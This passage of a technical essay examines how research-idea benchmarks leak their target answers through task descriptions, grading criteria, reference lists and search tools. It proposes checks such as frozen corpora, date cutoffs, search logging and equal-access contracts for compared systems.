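The difference between 4% and 34% is large, and keeping the method away from the question writer probably explains a good part of it. The exact ratio is less certain because DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote PaperGym's criteria, looked for leaks and scored the proposals. If it tends to overestimate how specific its own criteria are, PaperGym's rates will be too low. For PaperGym-Design, the model had also already rejected criteria using much the same test it later used to detect leaks. Wang and colleagues report no human check of the detector's answers and no trial with planted leaks.

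Detector errors matter most when the measured rate is low. Let *s* be the share of inferable criteria that the detector catches, *f* the share of other criteria that it flags by mistake, and π the true rate. The observed rate is then

*p* = *s*π + *f*(1 − π),

which gives π = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). Suppose the detector catches 80% of inferable criteria and wrongly flags 3% of the others. PaperGym-20k's true rate would be 0.9% and that of ResearchPlanGen-ArXiv 40%. If the detector instead catches only half and never flags one by mistake, the true rates would be 7.5% and 68%. These error rates are invented, but ResearchPlanGen comes out far worse in both cases. The order would change only if the detector behaved very differently on the two datasets, which a second detector from another model family and a few hundred human labels could check.

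A leakage rate below 4% is harder to reconcile with how PaperGym produces its criteria. For each question, DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes ten criteria after reading the question and the reference answer, and ten more after reading only the question. It then removes duplicates, ranks the rest by their importance to the reference answer and keeps ten. A criterion that a model wrote from the question alone is inferable from the question in the ordinary sense. If one in ten of the final criteria were written this way, the leakage rate by that standard would be at least 10%.

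Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the criteria written from the question alone remain in the merged set, but their training experiments suggest that some do. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with different sets of criteria and tested it on PaperGym-Innov. It scored 14.16 with the merged criteria, 13.19 with those written from the question alone, and 12.29 with those written from the question and the answer. If almost all the merged criteria had been based on the answer, the model should have scored about the same with them as with the answer-based criteria alone. This is weak evidence, because the gaps are small and the ranking step could also explain the difference.

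The low rate probably depends on the word "directly" in the detector's instructions. The detector seems to flag criteria that the question states or nearly states, but not those that a competent researcher would think of after reading it. This makes the test useful for detecting paraphrased criteria, but less useful for detecting a question that steers the reader towards one solution.

A model may not meet a criterion even when it can be inferred from the question. On ResearchPlanGen-ML, the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 20.28 out of 100 for meeting the criteria, although the detector classified 31.29% of them as inferable. The model must have missed some of those, so a leakage rate can't simply be subtracted from a score.

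Wang and colleagues also compared PaperGym with RubricHub Science as training data, using the same small model and training procedure for both. The model trained on PaperGym won 58.1% of three-way comparisons, against 28.2% for the one trained on RubricHub and 13.7% for the untrained model. Lower leakage may have helped, but the datasets differ in many other ways, including which papers and criteria they contain, so the result supports PaperGym as a whole without isolating the effect of leakage.

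### Asking a model to guess the target

INSPIRE's auditor, the model that tries to identify each target without search tools, reads the detailed brief and returns a guess, its confidence and its reasons. INSPIRE flags the brief if the auditor makes a guess with a confidence of at least 0.5. A program also records how many words the brief shares with the target's title, but this number does not affect the flag.

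The flag shows whether a brief identifies a paper, but a brief can reveal the method without identifying the paper, as in the spectral-imaging example, where the auditor guessed that the method used Mamba. A list of desired properties might be enough to prompt such a guess. For example, many specialists would think of Mamba if a brief described a network that relates distant parts of an image using compute that grows only linearly with the image's size. A correct guess at the mechanism would give a system a useful search term in INSPIRE, which grades the earlier papers that the system finds, but it would give away much of the answer in a benchmark that grades ideas.

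Whether the auditor can name the target paper also depends on its training data. INSPIRE's test papers date from 2025 and 2026, and an auditor whose training ended before a paper appeared cannot recall its title, however much the brief reveals. With an older, famous paper, the auditor may recognise it from a faint clue, and then the flag partly reflects recall. Ding and colleagues selected influential papers, which makes such recognition more likely. Grading the auditor's reasons against the target's method would avoid much of this problem, because a model can predict a mechanism even if the paper was not in its training data.

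The audit sorts the briefs into a clean set and a flagged set. Ding and colleagues planned to base the main results on the clean briefs and report flagged and combined results alongside them. But the paper contains only one set of scores, for 476 targets, and does not give the number of flagged briefs. It therefore offers no evidence on whether systems do better when a brief is identifiable. Even separate scores would need careful interpretation, since flagged papers may be better known and their references easier to find. Ding and colleagues caution that the sorting describes the result of an automatic screen and does not validate each brief, and they suggest independent studies of what the briefs still reveal.

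### Reading a sample by hand

In *IdeaScientist*, a model that has read the complete target paper writes the description. Because this could leak clues, the team manually compared 50 randomly chosen descriptions with their source papers. They found no method-specific terms, assumptions, examples or ways of dividing the problem that would reveal the solution. This definition of a leak is broader than PaperGym's or INSPIRE's.

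A clean sample of this size still leaves room for a fair number of leaks. If a share *p* of all descriptions leaks, the chance that a random sample of 50 contains none is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the result allows at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

Finding no leaks is therefore compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 5.8%, which would be 16 descriptions in *IdeaScientist*'s test set of 277 papers. Lowering that limit to 1% would require checking 299 descriptions without finding a leak. That is more than the test set contains, so a builder might as well read every description.

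The 5.8% limit holds only if the readers catch every leak. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to about 11.6%. *IdeaScientist* does not report how many people read each description or how often they agreed.

Agreement matters because some cases, such as the statement about CoDaPO, depend on judgement. Another is a case study on safety rules that can be switched on or off for each request. The problem statement requires the language model's weights to stay fixed and allows "small control components" to be trained on examples. The target's method keeps the weights fixed and trains a small set of control tokens, which are extra inputs placed before the user's question.

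A strict reader could call either statement a leak if the systems received it as published. A more lenient reader would say that neither contains the solution, because the CoDaPO statement omits the rule for valuing questions and the safety statement does not mention tokens. A result of zero would be easier to interpret if two readers worked independently, after agreeing on a few borderline examples like these.

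*IdeaScientist* also includes most of the steps of a stronger check, but uses them to test whether a generated proposal is obvious. A model reads the problem and the three nearest earlier papers and, without seeing the proposal, derives up to three possible mechanisms. A separate model call then compares the proposal with this fixed list.

A benchmark builder could replace the proposal with the target's method and run the procedure twice, once with the full description and once with only a broad topic. If the list includes the target's mechanism much more often with the full description, the additional text leaks it. The model would have to produce the idea, whereas PaperGym's detector has to recognise it. The earlier papers would represent what a well-read researcher already knows, so an idea that follows from them alone would not count as leakage. The test requires a model whose training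 ended before the target paper appeared, so that it cannot reproduce the method from memory.

### What a vaguer description costs

A builder could pass all of these checks by removing almost everything from the description, but that would cause problems in scoring. The table shows the invented flood problem at three levels of detail.

| Level | Description | Sound answers |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Propose a research idea about flood forecasting. | Better use of rainfall radar, cheaper sensors, clearer public warnings, forecasts for rivers without gauges, and many others |
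| Problem | Flood models work well on rivers where gauges have recorded water levels for decades. Most rivers have no gauge. Propose a way to forecast floods on them. | Satellite measurements, physical simulation, learning from similar rivers, temporary gauges |
| Diagnosis | Models trained on rivers with gauges do poorly on other rivers because they treat all training rivers as equally informative, even though soil, slope and vegetation differ. Propose a better way to train them. | Weighting the training rivers by similarity, or something close to it |

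A system given only the topic could design an excellent public warning service and score nothing under target recovery, while a system given the diagnosis could score well by rewording the complaint as an instruction. The middle version tests whether a system can find a good approach to a stated problem, although the answer key still contains only one of several good approaches.

Suppose a description leaves *m* equally good approaches open and a strong system picks one at random. Its pick matches the target with probability 1/*m*, which is 2% for 50 approaches, 25% for four and 100% for one, even though the system is equally capable in all three cases. A builder who adds detail to the descriptions between two versions of a benchmark could therefore mistake the resulting rise in scores for an improvement in the systems.

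Very low scores also make it hard to tell systems apart. If each system is tested on its own random set of items, it takes roughly 290 items per system to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a system that matches 30% of targets from one that matches 20%, at a 5% significance level. Distinguishing 3% from 2% takes about 3,800 items per system. Using the same items for both systems would usually reduce these numbers, but the vaguer benchmark would still need to be far larger.

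Fairly detailed descriptions can also leave room for real alternatives. In *IdeaScientist*'s case study on safety rules, nine automated systems received the same problem. Their proposals included add-on modules for each rule, adjustments to the model's internal signals, separate models that score the output as it is written, and written instructions. Only one proposal, which encodes the active rules as extra signals for the model, comes close to the target's control tokens. Across the test set, an LLM judge gave the trained *IdeaScientist* system an average of 0.804 for proposal quality but 0.299 for agreement with the target. The two scales are not equivalent, but a benchmark that reported only agreement would have made these proposals look much worse.

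Grading criteria involve the same trade-off. For PaperGym-Design, Wang and colleagues ask for criteria that nobody could guess without knowing the reference solution, such as a particular control or a property of the dataset. A criterion like that hardly leaks, but a plan with a different, equally good control can fail it. The highest score any model reached on this set was 39.63 out of 100. Models presumably lost some marks for sound plans that differed from the reference solution, and the leakage rate doesn't measure how many.

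Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *DRBench Pro*, a benchmark of systems that write research reports. They generate each question and its hidden criteria from the same group of linked Wikipedia articles, so that the criteria stay within the scope of the question, and they discourage the question writer from listing the hidden entities. This suits reports, because the criteria check coverage of known facts and a good researcher should anticipate many of them. It would be riskier for research ideas, because the shared material would include the idea itself.

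Benchmarks without an answer key can use vaguer task descriptions. Zhao and colleagues use one LLM judge to rank four proposals for the same seed by quality and another to search the literature for overlapping work. No proposal loses marks for failing to match a set answer, and the quality judge can also assess whether the system chose a worthwhile problem.

A vague proposal can still do well under this kind of scoring. In their experiment, GPT-5.5 without search or special instructions had the highest average for novelty, 3.73 out of 5, but came last for quality on all 100 seeds. It proposed nearly the same generic scheme whatever the topic, and the scheme was too vague to overlap with any particular earlier paper.

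For target recovery, a reasonable compromise is to state the unmet need and the constraints on any solution, but leave out explanations of why earlier methods fail. An explanation can stay if papers from before the target already give it, because a researcher starting the project could have read it there. When it's unclear whether a sentence belongs to the problem or the solution, a benchmark builder can run the same systems on the item with and without that sentence.

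## Supplying prior literature without supplying the target

Even a carefully worded task is no protection if the system can find the answer in the papers or search results it receives.

In the flood example, a live search could return the target paper, its preprint, a later summary or the page where its authors share their code. A builder can catch this retrieval leakage by checking the search results.

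A reference list copied from the target is harder to judge for leakage. Suppose it contains nine papers about flood models and one about giving more weight to training examples that resemble the case of interest. All ten came out before the target and none mentions its idea. But a system could still infer most of that idea from the list, because the tenth paper's inclusion suggests that the target applies this weighting to flood models.

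### Reference lists as hints

A short list of earlier papers can reveal more about the target than a long one if someone chose the papers knowing the target. *ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a hypothesis combines a research background with a few "inspirations", each a piece of knowledge from an earlier paper. For backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, the background is multi-layer logistic regression and the inspiration is the chain rule from calculus.

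Their program read the full text of 1,386 papers from 12 disciplines and picked out the inspirations, usually two or three per paper. It then checked that the paper's hypothesis needed each inspiration and that the inspirations, research question and background survey together covered the whole hypothesis. The inspirations therefore come close to listing the components of the target.

*ResearchBench* also tests whether models can find the inspiration papers on their own. Given the research question and 75 candidate papers, GPT-4o picked three and found 45.65% of the true inspirations, compared with 4% expected from random picks. There are 67,525 ways to choose three papers from 75, so naming the right three conveys up to log₂(67,525) ≈ 16 bits. GPT-4o could evidently work out part of this from the question, as a well-read researcher could, so only the rest counts as leakage. A real literature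 search is much harder than this test, in which two-thirds of the wrong candidates came from elsewhere in the discipline or from other disciplines.

Liu and colleagues gave ten models, most of them from 2024, the right inspirations and scored how well they covered the key points of the target's hypothesis. The models earned 43% to 57% of the available marks, so the inspirations still left them much to work out. The scores don't show how much the inspirations helped, because every model received them.

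Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, also worked backwards from the target. A language model extracted each paper's idea and named four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. Other models then read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and proposed a new idea. Between 47.1% and 64.2% of the models' ideas were attempts to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12.1% of the ideas in the published papers.

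The short list may encourage this, because the prompt asks for gaps across the supplied papers, although rewording the prompt made little difference. If so, a chosen list should help most when the target combines work from the listed papers. It could mislead a system when the target replaces one faulty component in a single earlier method, which the published papers did far more often than the models did.

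### IdeaBench and the length of the list

*IdeaBench* (Guo, Shariatmadari and colleagues, 2024) examines the effect of references more directly. Its 2,374 targets are biomedical papers from 2024. The models receive abstracts from the target's reference list but no topic, so they also have to infer what to work on from those abstracts.

The models read the whole reference list in one setting and five filtered references in the other. The filter keeps primary research papers that have at least five citations and are cited in the target paper's background section, so it uses the hidden text of the target to decide what the models read.

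With the full list, all seven models wrote ideas slightly more similar to the target. But that comparison changes both the length of the list and the filtering, so Guo and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the two effects. For targets with at least 15 references, GPT-4o Mini wrote ideas from different numbers of references, and GPT-4o rated the ideas' overlap with the target's abstract from 1 to 10.

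| References supplied | Overlap, filtered list | Overlap, unfiltered list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.95 | 2.64 |
| 5 | 5.09 | 4.91 |
| 10 | 5.72 | 5.51 |
| 15 | 6.00 | 5.75 |
| All | 5.92 | 6.30 |

The length of the reference list affects the score far more than filtering does. Going from one unfiltered reference to all of them adds 3.7 points, while filtering a list of fixed length adds at most 0.3 in these rows. When each list is supplied in full, the unfiltered one does better, perhaps because it is longer or because it includes papers cited outside the background section. Some of those papers are cited for a technique or a material, which can reveal the target paper's method.

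These figures don't show whether extra references help by supplying knowledge of the subject or by hinting at the idea through which papers were brought together. A model given 15 references gets more of both than a model given one. A benchmark builder could separate the two effects by giving a second group of runs the same number of equally old papers on the same subject that the target did not cite. If recovery falls sharply, much of it depended on the selection, provided that the substitute papers contain the knowledge the idea requires.

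### How Reconstruction controls the reading list

*Reconstruction*, by a different group (Chen and colleagues), supplies as much of the target paper's bibliography as its rules allow, rather than a hand-picked selection. The targets came from the oral presentations at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, and from five Nature journals. For each target, a program merged the reference lists from several databases and, when it could get the PDF, from the paper itself. It then looked up each reference's title, abstract and date.

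The program cuts off the reference list at the target's publication date and drops undated references, since they could fall on either side of the cutoff. This loses some earlier work, but keeping undated references would let in the records that are hardest to check. A target needs at least three remaining references to stay in the benchmark.

The anonymous labels on the references hide where each paper appeared, because that information might help a model identify the target. Chen and colleagues then freeze the list, so every model and every later experiment uses the same papers. Otherwise, a database update between two runs could change which papers the models read, and any effect on the results would look like a difference between systems.

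Each hypothesis must cite the references that support it. No model judges its own hypotheses, which stops models from favouring their own work but does nothing about leakage. In the main results, the other six models each judge a hypothesis, and the benchmark averages their verdicts.

Chen and colleagues also tested the four best models as a team. Each model wrote five hypotheses, the others reviewed them, and the original model could revise its own. A tournament then picked five winners from the twenty, without web search. The table gives the percentage of hypotheses that matched the target.

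| Field | Targets | Seven single models | Team of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 120 | 3.4–8.2 | 22.9 |
| Astronomy | 85 | 5.3–14.7 | 36.5 |
| Chemistry | 105 | 6.6–15.0 | 38.4 |
| Materials | 117 | 5.9–14.0 | 40.1 |
| Medicine | 78 | 4.8–14.6 | 41.6 |
| Physics | 138 | 6.7–15.0 | 36.4 |

Machine learning was the hardest field for every model. Besides better reasoning, the team's advantage could come from having more candidates to choose from, hypotheses about twice as long, or a different panel of judges.

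### Results by knowledge cutoff

None of these rules affects what a model remembers, so Chen and colleagues compared each target's earliest public date with each model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. They had to estimate four of the seven cutoffs from release dates. They also split the targets into the 407 that were public by the latest cutoff, March 22, 2026, and the 236 that became public later. The match rates below are percentages averaged over the six fields.

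| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Targets public by the model's cutoff | All targets | Public by March 22, 2026 | Public later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Jan 2026 | 40.4% | 13.3 | 14.6 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | Feb 2026 | 48.2% | 12.8 | 14.2 | 10.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Mar 2026 (estimate) | 63.3% | 10.0 | 10.9 | 8.8 |
| GLM 5.2 | Feb 2026 (estimate) | 49.9% | 9.3 | 10.5 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Jan 2025 | 5.1% | 8.9 | 9.8 | 7.8 |
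| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Dec 2025 (estimate) | 22.6% | 6.3 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Jan 2026 (estimate) | 35.9% | 5.9 | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| Team of four | – | – | 36.0 | 39.6 | 31.1 |

Every model did better on the earlier targets, by 2.7 points on average. Gemini's gap was 2.0 points, even though its training data ended more than a year before the split and could have included only 33 of the 407 earlier targets. Something other than recall must therefore explain most of Gemini's gap, and it probably explains a good part of the other models' gaps too.

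Chen and colleagues likewise warn against attributing the gap to memory, since the two groups contain different papers and a different mix of fields. Their stronger evidence is that the models still matched targets that appeared after every cutoff. If the estimated cutoffs are right, the models must have inferred those ideas from the references and their general knowledge.

### The hindsight left in the bibliography

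Chen and colleagues contrast their benchmark with others that supply background or inspirations derived from the target. But the bibliography is also derived from the target. It leaves out papers that the target's authors read and found useless, and includes papers they needed only after they had the idea.

The tournament's judges must prefer the hypothesis that better fits "the latent research idea implied by that bibliography". This instruction makes sense for a system trying to recover a target, but a researcher starting a project has no such bibliography to interpret.

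For a little over half the target papers, the bibliography seems to contain enough for a strong model to produce a matching idea within five attempts, as judged by a fairly generous panel. The best single model in each field found at least one match on 55.1% of papers, and the team raised this only to 57.1%. Most of the team's gain therefore came from additional matches on papers that already had one.

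The choice of cutoff date may let in further hindsight. Chen and colleagues use the target's publication date as the cutoff for references, but its earliest public date when they study recall. The two dates can be far apart. Of the 643 targets they collected from conference and journal websites in 2026, 145 had been public before that year began. If the cutoff is the later date, a bibliography can include papers that other groups wrote in response to the target's preprint.

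One of their published examples shows how hard it can be to tell these routes apart. The target, "How much do language models memorize?", trains models on random data, which offers nothing to generalise from, and measures how many bits they can store. Kimi K3 proposed almost the same experiment. The target appeared on arXiv in May 2025, more than a year before the conference and about ten months before Kimi's estimated cutoff. Kimi may have reproduced the paper from its training data, derived the idea from older references, or drawn it from something that followed the preprint.

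Late references could also explain why Gemini did better on targets that became public earlier, because those papers had more time to gather responses before publication. Rebuilding the lists with the earliest public date as the cutoff would test this. A stricter test would use the reference list from the first preprint, before reviewers could ask for additions.

### AgentIdeaBench: a fixed list against the system's own search

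Letting the system find its own literature removes the hint that a supplied list can give, but brings back the risk that the system will find the target. *AGENTIDEABENCH* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested both arrangements on 40 narrow subfields from five disciplines. In the Static track, the model receives the subfield's name and a fixed set of references, each with a title and abstract. In the Active track, it receives only the name and may make up to ten calls to a tool that searches Semantic Scholar and fetches reference lists. In both tracks, it writes one hypothesis of 80 to 150 words.

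Mo and colleagues assembled each subfield's references from Semantic Scholar and, for the scored subfields, built the Static context using a "ground-truth" framing of the target. They don't explain how the framing shaped the choice of papers. The Static track may therefore contain a hint about the target that the Active track lacks.

The references look more like a standard reading list than a list of the target idea's components. Their median publication year is 2020, and their median citation count is 2,207. The papers that the agents found themselves have a median year of 2023 and a median of 16 citations. Only about 3% of the combined papers appear in both sets.

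Three LLM critics score each hypothesis on a scale of 1 to 10 for originality, feasibility, clarity, impact and specificity, with extra weight on originality. They do not score similarity to the target. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Static | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.89 | 7.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.90 | 6.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.78 | 6.79 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 5.32 | 5.92 |
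| GLM-5.1 | 5.13 | 6.33 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3.80 | 3.54 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 4.02 | 3.20 |

In the main group of 28 models, nearly all with openly available weights, 19 scored higher in the Active track than in the Static track, and the average gain was 0.34. The quarter of models with the lowest Static scores lost 0.18, while the quarter with the highest gained 0.76. This pattern weakened when Mo and colleagues added the leading closed models, some of which already scored close to 7 in the Static track and gained little or nothing from searching.

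#### Whether the target affected the comparison

A hint in the fixed list would have favoured the Static track, so it can't explain why most models did better in the Active one. There is also no sign that a hint helped. On ten of the subfields, models averaged 4.72 with the fixed references and 4.82 with no literature, a difference within the noise. If ideas were scored by target recovery, the same references might matter much more, because a hint towards the published idea would directly earn marks.

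Leakage is a greater concern in the Active track. The critics check originality against papers dated up to May 31, 2026, but Mo and colleagues describe no date limit on the agents' own searches, which ran in June and July 2026. An agent could have found the target or a later paper about it.

If an agent copied the target, the critics would probably find the same paper in their search and mark the hypothesis down for originality. Feasibility and specificity could still rise, because someone has already made the copied methods work. The observed changes roughly fit this pattern. Feasibility rose by 1.21 points and specificity by 0.58, while originality fell by a statistically insignificant 0.14. Under the benchmark's weights, feasibility accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain. Mo and colleagues give a more ordinary explanation, that reading relevant papers makes proposals more concrete,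 and it fits the results equally well.

They also ran a replay test, in which each model received the papers its own agent had found but could not search. Replay scored 4.80, much closer to Static (4.72) than to Active (5.06) on the same items. Mo and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from the process of searching, not from the papers it found.

The test is weaker than it sounds because the replayed list contains only the first ten papers the agent found. A single search can return ten papers, so the first query may fill the whole list. The replay would omit anything the agent found later, possibly including the target. Mo and colleagues stored their search records, so checking the results for each target would show whether the replay left out any targets the agent had found.

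### Why a date filter can fail

The answer can leak in several ways even when everything published after the target is hidden.

First, a date filter can admit an earlier version of the target. A filter set to the conference date of the memorization paper would admit its preprint and more than a year of responses to it. Earlier versions may also let models recall targets from training. Guo and colleagues argue that models trained before 2024 cannot have seen targets from 2024, but outside the top conferences they kept only papers that already had at least 20 citations. A paper that gathers that many within months of publication has quite possibly been online for longer.

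A page can also change while its date stays the same. Authors revise preprints, survey writers add sections, and programmers update their code's description. A survey first posted before the target may now discuss it. Some records have no date or a wrong one, and a filter that checks only the year lets in papers published after the target in the same year.

Even if every paper is dated correctly, the ranking of search results can reflect information from after the target was published. Many search tools favour papers with more citations, and today's counts include citations from the target and the work that followed it. An obscure paper that became important because of the target would then rank highly in a search meant to simulate one done before the target existed.

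### A procedure for search tools

The following steps assume that a builder has the target's details and controls the search tool.

1. Freeze the corpus if possible. Collect papers on each subject from before the target, save the text that systems will read, and let them search only this collection. Start from the subject and not the target's reference list, or the collection will contain the same hint. Saving identifiers alone is not enough. Mo and colleagues release identifiers without abstracts for licensing reasons, so anyone repeating their experiment has to download the abstracts again and may get revised text. A builder with the same restriction can keep a private copy and publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the text does.

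2. Find the target's first public date across all versions, including preprints, conference submissions, workshop papers and advance online publication. Use the earliest as the cutoff. For the papers in the corpus, use the date of the exact version supplied, because a revision may describe something the original did not. When only a month is known, assume the first day for the target and the last day for the other papers. Leave out documents without a date. A margin before the cutoff, such as the three months that INSPIRE uses, also removes some closely related work from groups who had the idea at about the same time.

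3. Block the target by title and identifier, covering every version, its code page and its project page. Apply the block to everything the tool returns, including reference lists and extracts from other papers, because a system can learn a good deal from a title alone. Remove blocked results silently and fill the gap with the next result. A message that a paper is unavailable would tell the system that it was close to the answer.

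4. Try to break the filter before testing any system. Search for the target's title, the name of its method and a few reworded sentences from its abstract, using the same tool that the systems will use. The reworded sentences matter most, since they can find descriptions that never mention the title.

5. Log every returned document with the query, time, rank and exact text shown. Include results that the system never opened, as a title and two lines of summary may be enough. The log should also cover searches by any component that criticises or ranks ideas for the system, since its comments can pass on what it found.

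6. Search the logs for later descriptions of the target. Start with papers that cite it, then look for its method's name and for passages close to its main idea, and have a person read the closest ones. A passage from before the cutoff that already contains the idea is not a leak, but it suggests that the target was less original than the benchmark assumes. A passage from after the cutoff is a leak. The builder should block that document and run the item again for every system, because those that missed it the first time might have found it on another attempt.

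With a live web search, the builder can't freeze the collection or know every page that describes the target, so the last two steps become the main protection. They can reveal a leak only after it has happened, and only if the logs include the text that the system read.

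## Giving every compared system the same access

A leak raises the scores of the systems it reaches, and if it reaches only some of them, it can also change which one scores highest. A benchmark that compares several systems therefore has to control any databases, search engines and helper models that come with each system, as well as the task description and the reading list.

An input contract specifies what every system may use, and an output contract specifies what every system must submit. Besides limiting leakage, they help control other advantages, such as extra literature, extra attempts or a longer answer. These can raise a system's score even when its method is no better, and their effect can't be distinguished from a leak's in a table of results.

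### What the contract fixes

| Item | What to write down | What goes wrong if systems differ |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | Every field a system may read, with all others forbidden | One program passes on a hidden method summary that the others never see |
| Documents and tools | The exact collection and search tool, and any database prepared from papers | A better library looks like better reasoning, or one search engine returns the target |
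| Cutoff date | One date each for the documents and the base model's training data | A system with newer material may know the target or the papers that followed it |
| Training data | The benchmark items and fields a system may learn from | One system adapts to the benchmark while the others meet it for the first time |
| Budget | The most tokens (pieces of text a model reads or writes) or model calls per item, including drafts and critics | Extra attempts look like a better method |
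| Proposals | Number, length and sections, and a rule for failures | Longer or more numerous proposals get more chances to match or impress |

The contract should list the fields that systems may read. If it lists only the forbidden fields, any field the builder adds in a later release will reach every system that loads the whole record.

Differences in access to literature can account for much of a system's apparent advantage. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes CAR, a system that turns up to 20 papers into a network of concepts and develops an idea over several rounds. The study compared CAR with a single prompt to the same language model, given no papers. On a 0 to 10 scale for the novelty of the method, CAR led by 1.27 points with GPT-5.4 and by 1.87 with GLM-5.2. Its lead fell to 0.40 and 0.36 points over a version of CAR that had the same papers but wrote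 its proposal in one step, and neither lead was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the original gap therefore came from what the two versions shared, such as the papers and the proposal format.

The form of a proposal can matter just as much. *InsightPro* tests a system that draws on a database of condensed research findings and writes its ideas as short cards. The paper scores both the cards and longer research plans expanded from them. For the multi-agent version with GPT-6 Astra, average soundness rose from 3.79 out of 5 for the cards to 4.08 for the plans, although the core ideas stayed the same. That rise is larger than the cards' lead of about 0.05 over the best rival system on soundness. Some of it may come from extra literature, because the system could look up more papers while expanding a card.

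A benchmark also needs a rule for scoring failed attempts. In the same experiments, a rival system called CycleResearcher failed to produce a usable proposal in 155 of 190 attempts with the model GLM-5.3-Flash. The system limits output length, and a model can use up that limit on reasoning before it finishes writing. The team left failures out of the averages, so CycleResearcher's score with this model is based on 35 proposals. In a separate test of whether systems could recover later papers, the team counted failures as zero. Leaving failures out measures the quality of finished proposals, while counting them as zero also measures reliability, so a benchmark builder should choose between the two before seeing any results.

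### The contract in Evolving Idea Graphs

*Evolving Idea Graphs with Learnable Edits-and-Commits for Multi-Agent Scientific Ideation* specifies both an input and an output contract. Its system, EIG, has five agents with different roles, such as proposing a mechanism or checking novelty. They build a shared graph whose nodes are claims, methods and test plans, and whose links mark relations such as support or contradiction. In each round, all active agents receive the same version of the graph and suggest changes. A small trained controller picks one action per agent and decides when the graph is ready to become a proposal.

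For items from AI Idea Bench, every system receives the topic and reference information but none of the target's hidden fields. For items from LiveIdeaBench, every system receives a prompt built around a keyword and must not see any idea text held out for scoring. Each system returns one proposal in the same format. In the main comparison, all systems run on Qwen3-8B.

The test set has 512 items (the paper calls them groups), 256 from each benchmark. The team trained and tuned the controller on 400 separate items, and a check found no item in both sets. Scores are on a scale of 0 to 10.

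| System | AI Idea Bench | LiveIdeaBench | Tokens per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation, a single call | 5.88 | 6.56 | 1,690 |
| Self-Refine, which criticises and rewrites its draft | 5.98 | 6.62 | 6,010 |
| Graph of Thoughts, a general reasoning method | 6.24 | 6.72 | 17,790 |
| AI-Researcher | 7.10 | 6.80 | 14,810 |
| SciPIP | 6.94 | 6.79 | 16,420 |
| VirSci | 6.95 | 6.81 | 14,140 |
| EIG | 7.69 | 7.12 | 13,750 |

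#### Budget

EIG beats direct generation by 1.81 points on AI Idea Bench, but it uses about eight times as many tokens. The comparison with AI-Researcher, SciPIP and VirSci is fairer because the team raised those systems' budgets to at least EIG's level by giving them more of their usual work, such as extra starting ideas or rounds of discussion. With the larger budget, AI-Researcher reached 7.10, which closes about two-thirds of the gap between direct generation and EIG.

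The extra tokens made almost no difference to scores. SciPIP's token use rose from 6,510 to 16,420 and its AI Idea Bench score rose by 0.01 points, while VirSci used more than twice as many tokens as before and its score fell by 0.02. Graph of Thoughts used more tokens than EIG and scored much lower. Token use at test time is therefore unlikely to explain EIG's lead over these systems, although they might have improved more if they had used the extra tokens differently.

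#### Training

The token counts leave out the roughly 5.55 million tokens used to prepare the controller's training data. Spread over the 512 test items, these would add about 10,800 tokens per item. The data only has to be prepared once, so the share per item would shrink if the system were used on more items.

Access to training items may matter more than this cost. The team trained EIG's controller on 400 items from AI Idea Bench and LiveIdeaBench, the same two benchmarks used to evaluate EIG, and the paper describes no matching training for the rivals. When the team replaced the trained controller with fixed rules, EIG scored 7.05 on AI Idea Bench and 6.72 on LiveIdeaBench, no better than the best rival with the same budget on either benchmark, so its lead depends on the trained controller.

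The training probably did not teach the controller any answers, because its labels came from a rule-based program that assessed how well supported and complete each graph was, using only information visible in the graph. Training is also a legitimate part of EIG's method. But if a contract offered every team the same 400 items for tuning, the results would show how much of the lead comes from the method and how much from practice on the benchmark.

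#### The expert study

Twelve researchers also judged proposals for 24 of the test items without knowing which system had written each one. Three reviewers scored each item, giving 72 judgments per system. EIG averaged 4.01 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.50 for VirSci, the next-best system, and 2.64 for direct generation. EIG's advantage was clearest on significance and clarity. On novelty it led Graph of Thoughts by only 0.10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

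The reviewers did not see the target papers, so they could not reward a proposal just for matching one. This makes it less likely that EIG's lead comes only from closeness to those papers. The paper reports a 95% interval of 0.36 to 0.65 for EIG's lead over VirSci on overall quality. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than that, because the calculation treats the 72 judgments as independent even though three reviewers judged each pair of proposals.

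#### What the team checked

The team recorded token use and checked the training and test items for overlap. The appendix on matched budgets (F.6) states that all systems received identical inputs, but it doesn't describe any search of the prompts for hidden text. The paper also leaves unclear whether compared systems that normally look up literature, such as AI-Researcher and SciPIP, could still use their own sources. If they could, the systems did not have the same access. An outsider could investigate both points by running the released code and saving every prompt and search result.

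The output contract requires the same format from all systems, but the competing systems could keep their own output limits where their code required it. The paper doesn't report the length of the final proposals.

#### What equal access leaves open

The permitted topic still comes from the target paper, as the audit of AI Idea Bench showed. The base model's training data may also have included the target papers, because Qwen3-8B came out in 2025, after most of them were public. The paper's list of limitations (appendix L) covers untested ideas, the rule-based training labels and the simple graph format, but not leakage or recall.

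Giving every system the same leaked text does not make the leak's effect equal. Let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be the scores that two systems would get without a leak, and let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be their inflation. The difference between their reported scores is

(*S*₁ − *S*₂) + (*g*₁ − *g*₂).

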